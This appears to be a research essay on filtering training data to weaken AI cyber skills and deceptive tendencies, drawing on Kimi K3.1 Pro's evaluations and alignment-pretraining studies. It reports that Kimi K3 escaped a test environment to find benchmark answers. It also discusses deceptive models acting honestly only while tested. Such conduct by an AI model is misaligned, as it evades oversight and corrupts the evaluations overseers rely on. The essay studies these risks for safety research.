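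It may have had that knowledge. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more computation spent on post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Kimi K3 came out in July, so its pretraining was already over, and the cuts could not undo what it had learned about security. K3 might have understood many attacks but been too unreliable to carry them out. More programming practice could then have helped the model use what it already knew, rather than rebuilding a skill from scratch.

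This makes Kimi K3.1 Pro a poor test of whether filtering can remove a skill. Filtering is much less effective when it starts partway through pretraining, and Moonshot started even later. To find out whether programming alone can rebuild the skill, a developer would need to filter security material from every stage, then give the model the same reinforcement learning on general code. This is close to the study O'Brien proposed, but adds large-scale programming practice.

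There is also no published relearning test, and Antipov notes that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore what Moonshot tried to weaken. Outsiders can finetune the released weights, but they don't have the unfiltered version for comparison. Moonshot could give both versions the same small amount of security training and measure how quickly the gap in their performance closed. If training on a few dozen tasks closed it, the filtering would offer little protection against anyone able to finetune the model.

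### Independent tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Artificial Analysis tested the filtered model at its launch, before the weights were public. The model scored 95% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, a security benchmark, compared with 58% for Kimi K3, and 64% on the Cyber Index, compared with 41%. Artificial Analysis (2026) designed the index to measure how well agents find and fix vulnerabilities, so the gain is good news for defenders and fits with Moonshot's aim of keeping the model useful to them. It also shows how hard it is to separate defensive from offensive uses, because attackers need to find vulnerabilities too.

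The UK AI Security Institute tested attacks more directly. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. Neither completed the hardest range. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had withheld from the public.

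*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models used the same tools and had no internet access. The institute tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and Kimi as Moonshot served it. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42. Refusals therefore added no protection in these tests beyond whatever Moonshot's filtering gave.

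These results show that the released model is still capable on offensive tasks, but they don't measure the effect of the filtering, because the institute had no unfiltered version to test. In July, the institute had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on such tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out four months after Mythos 5, and its weights followed in the fifth month, so the filtering did not visibly widen the gap, though it may have kept the gap from shrinking further.

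### Text about AI and the conduct of models

A model with a dangerous skill does harm only if someone directs it to or if it tends to use the skill on its own. Kimi K3 showed such a tendency in August. Constantin reports that it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Removing hacking knowledge might have made the escape harder but would not have removed the tendency to cheat.

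Some tendencies may come from what models read about AI. The internet contains many stories and arguments about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model learns from this text how an AI is likely to behave, and may behave that way once a developer turns it into an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI.

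Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI to the training data noticeably increased models' misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about aligned AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not eliminate them.

Good examples in pretraining can still help after a model has become an assistant, which is encouraging for developers. More worryingly, the influence of bad examples also survives, as the argument about suppression would predict. Training a model to be an assistant suppresses some of its tendencies from pretraining without fully replacing them.

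However, surviving ordinary training is a fairly weak form of durability, because ordinary training is meant to make a model behave well, whereas an attacker would try to undo its good tendencies. A relearning test would finetune the models on a few examples of misconduct and measure whether those trained on documents about aligned AI took longer to start misbehaving. If ten examples were enough to make all of them misbehave, the added documents would improve a model's normal conduct but offer little tamper resistance.

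The largest reported improvement came from adding documents about aligned AI, which can change what a model treats as normal without removing its knowledge of the alternatives. If filtering instead removed everything about deceptive AI, the model might be less useful to people who study it and might fail to recognise it in another system.

The result can be reconciled with the benefit of training on 4chan, because the 4chan models also behaved worse until the researchers steered them. The toxic examples helped only when combined with a method that targeted toxicity, and that method needed labelled examples. This approach is harder to apply to deception, because people can usually label an insult by reading it, while labelling a lie may require knowing what the model believed.

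### Removing deception but not the understanding of it

An assistant has to understand deception to warn someone about a fraudulent email, follow the plot of a detective novel or help a historian assess propaganda. Removing that understanding would also make the model easier to deceive. A developer would therefore want to remove only the tendency to deceive.

Deception and honest communication share many abilities. To deceive someone, a model has to represent what is true, predict what the other person will believe, and choose words that lead them to a false belief. A teacher uses the first two abilities to correct a pupil's mistake. Only the choice to mislead is specific to deception, and it may take little extra information to learn. Unlearning facts about deception therefore looks like the wrong approach, because it would damage abilities that honest communication needs, and a model could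 still learn to mislead people from a few examples or from being rewarded for it.

The toxicity experiment gives some reason for hope. Adding 4chan data made models better at recognising abuse, while steering made them less likely to write it, so a model can understand a behaviour better and still tend towards it less. Deception is harder to remove because whether a sentence is a lie depends on the conversation, whereas a toxic sentence is toxic wherever it appears. A single direction in the activations may therefore not capture deception.

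Stopping a tendency from forming may be easier than removing it later. Ward and colleagues used gradient routing during reinforcement learning to train cheating into a removable part of the model as the model learned it. A developer could try the same with lies that earn a reward. This would not remove a tendency to deceive that the model had already picked up in pretraining, and the method would still need some reliably labeled examples of lying.

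A convincing test would have to measure understanding, behavior and relearning separately. Researchers could test understanding by asking the model to spot lies in transcripts and predict what a misled person will do. They could test behavior by giving it tasks where lying would help it succeed, without telling it to lie. To measure relearning, they could reward it for lying and count the examples it needed before it lied in situations unlike those it had trained on.

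The conduct test is the least reliable of these. A deceptive model that realised it was being tested could answer honestly until the test ended. Researchers testing for facts have a similar problem when a model hides what it knows, but they can finetune the model on some facts and see whether others come back. With deception, finetuning a model on lies might create the tendency it was supposed to reveal. A comparison model that had never shown signs of deception would help researchers tell whether finetuning had created the tendency or revealed it, if they could be confident that the comparison model was honest to begin with.
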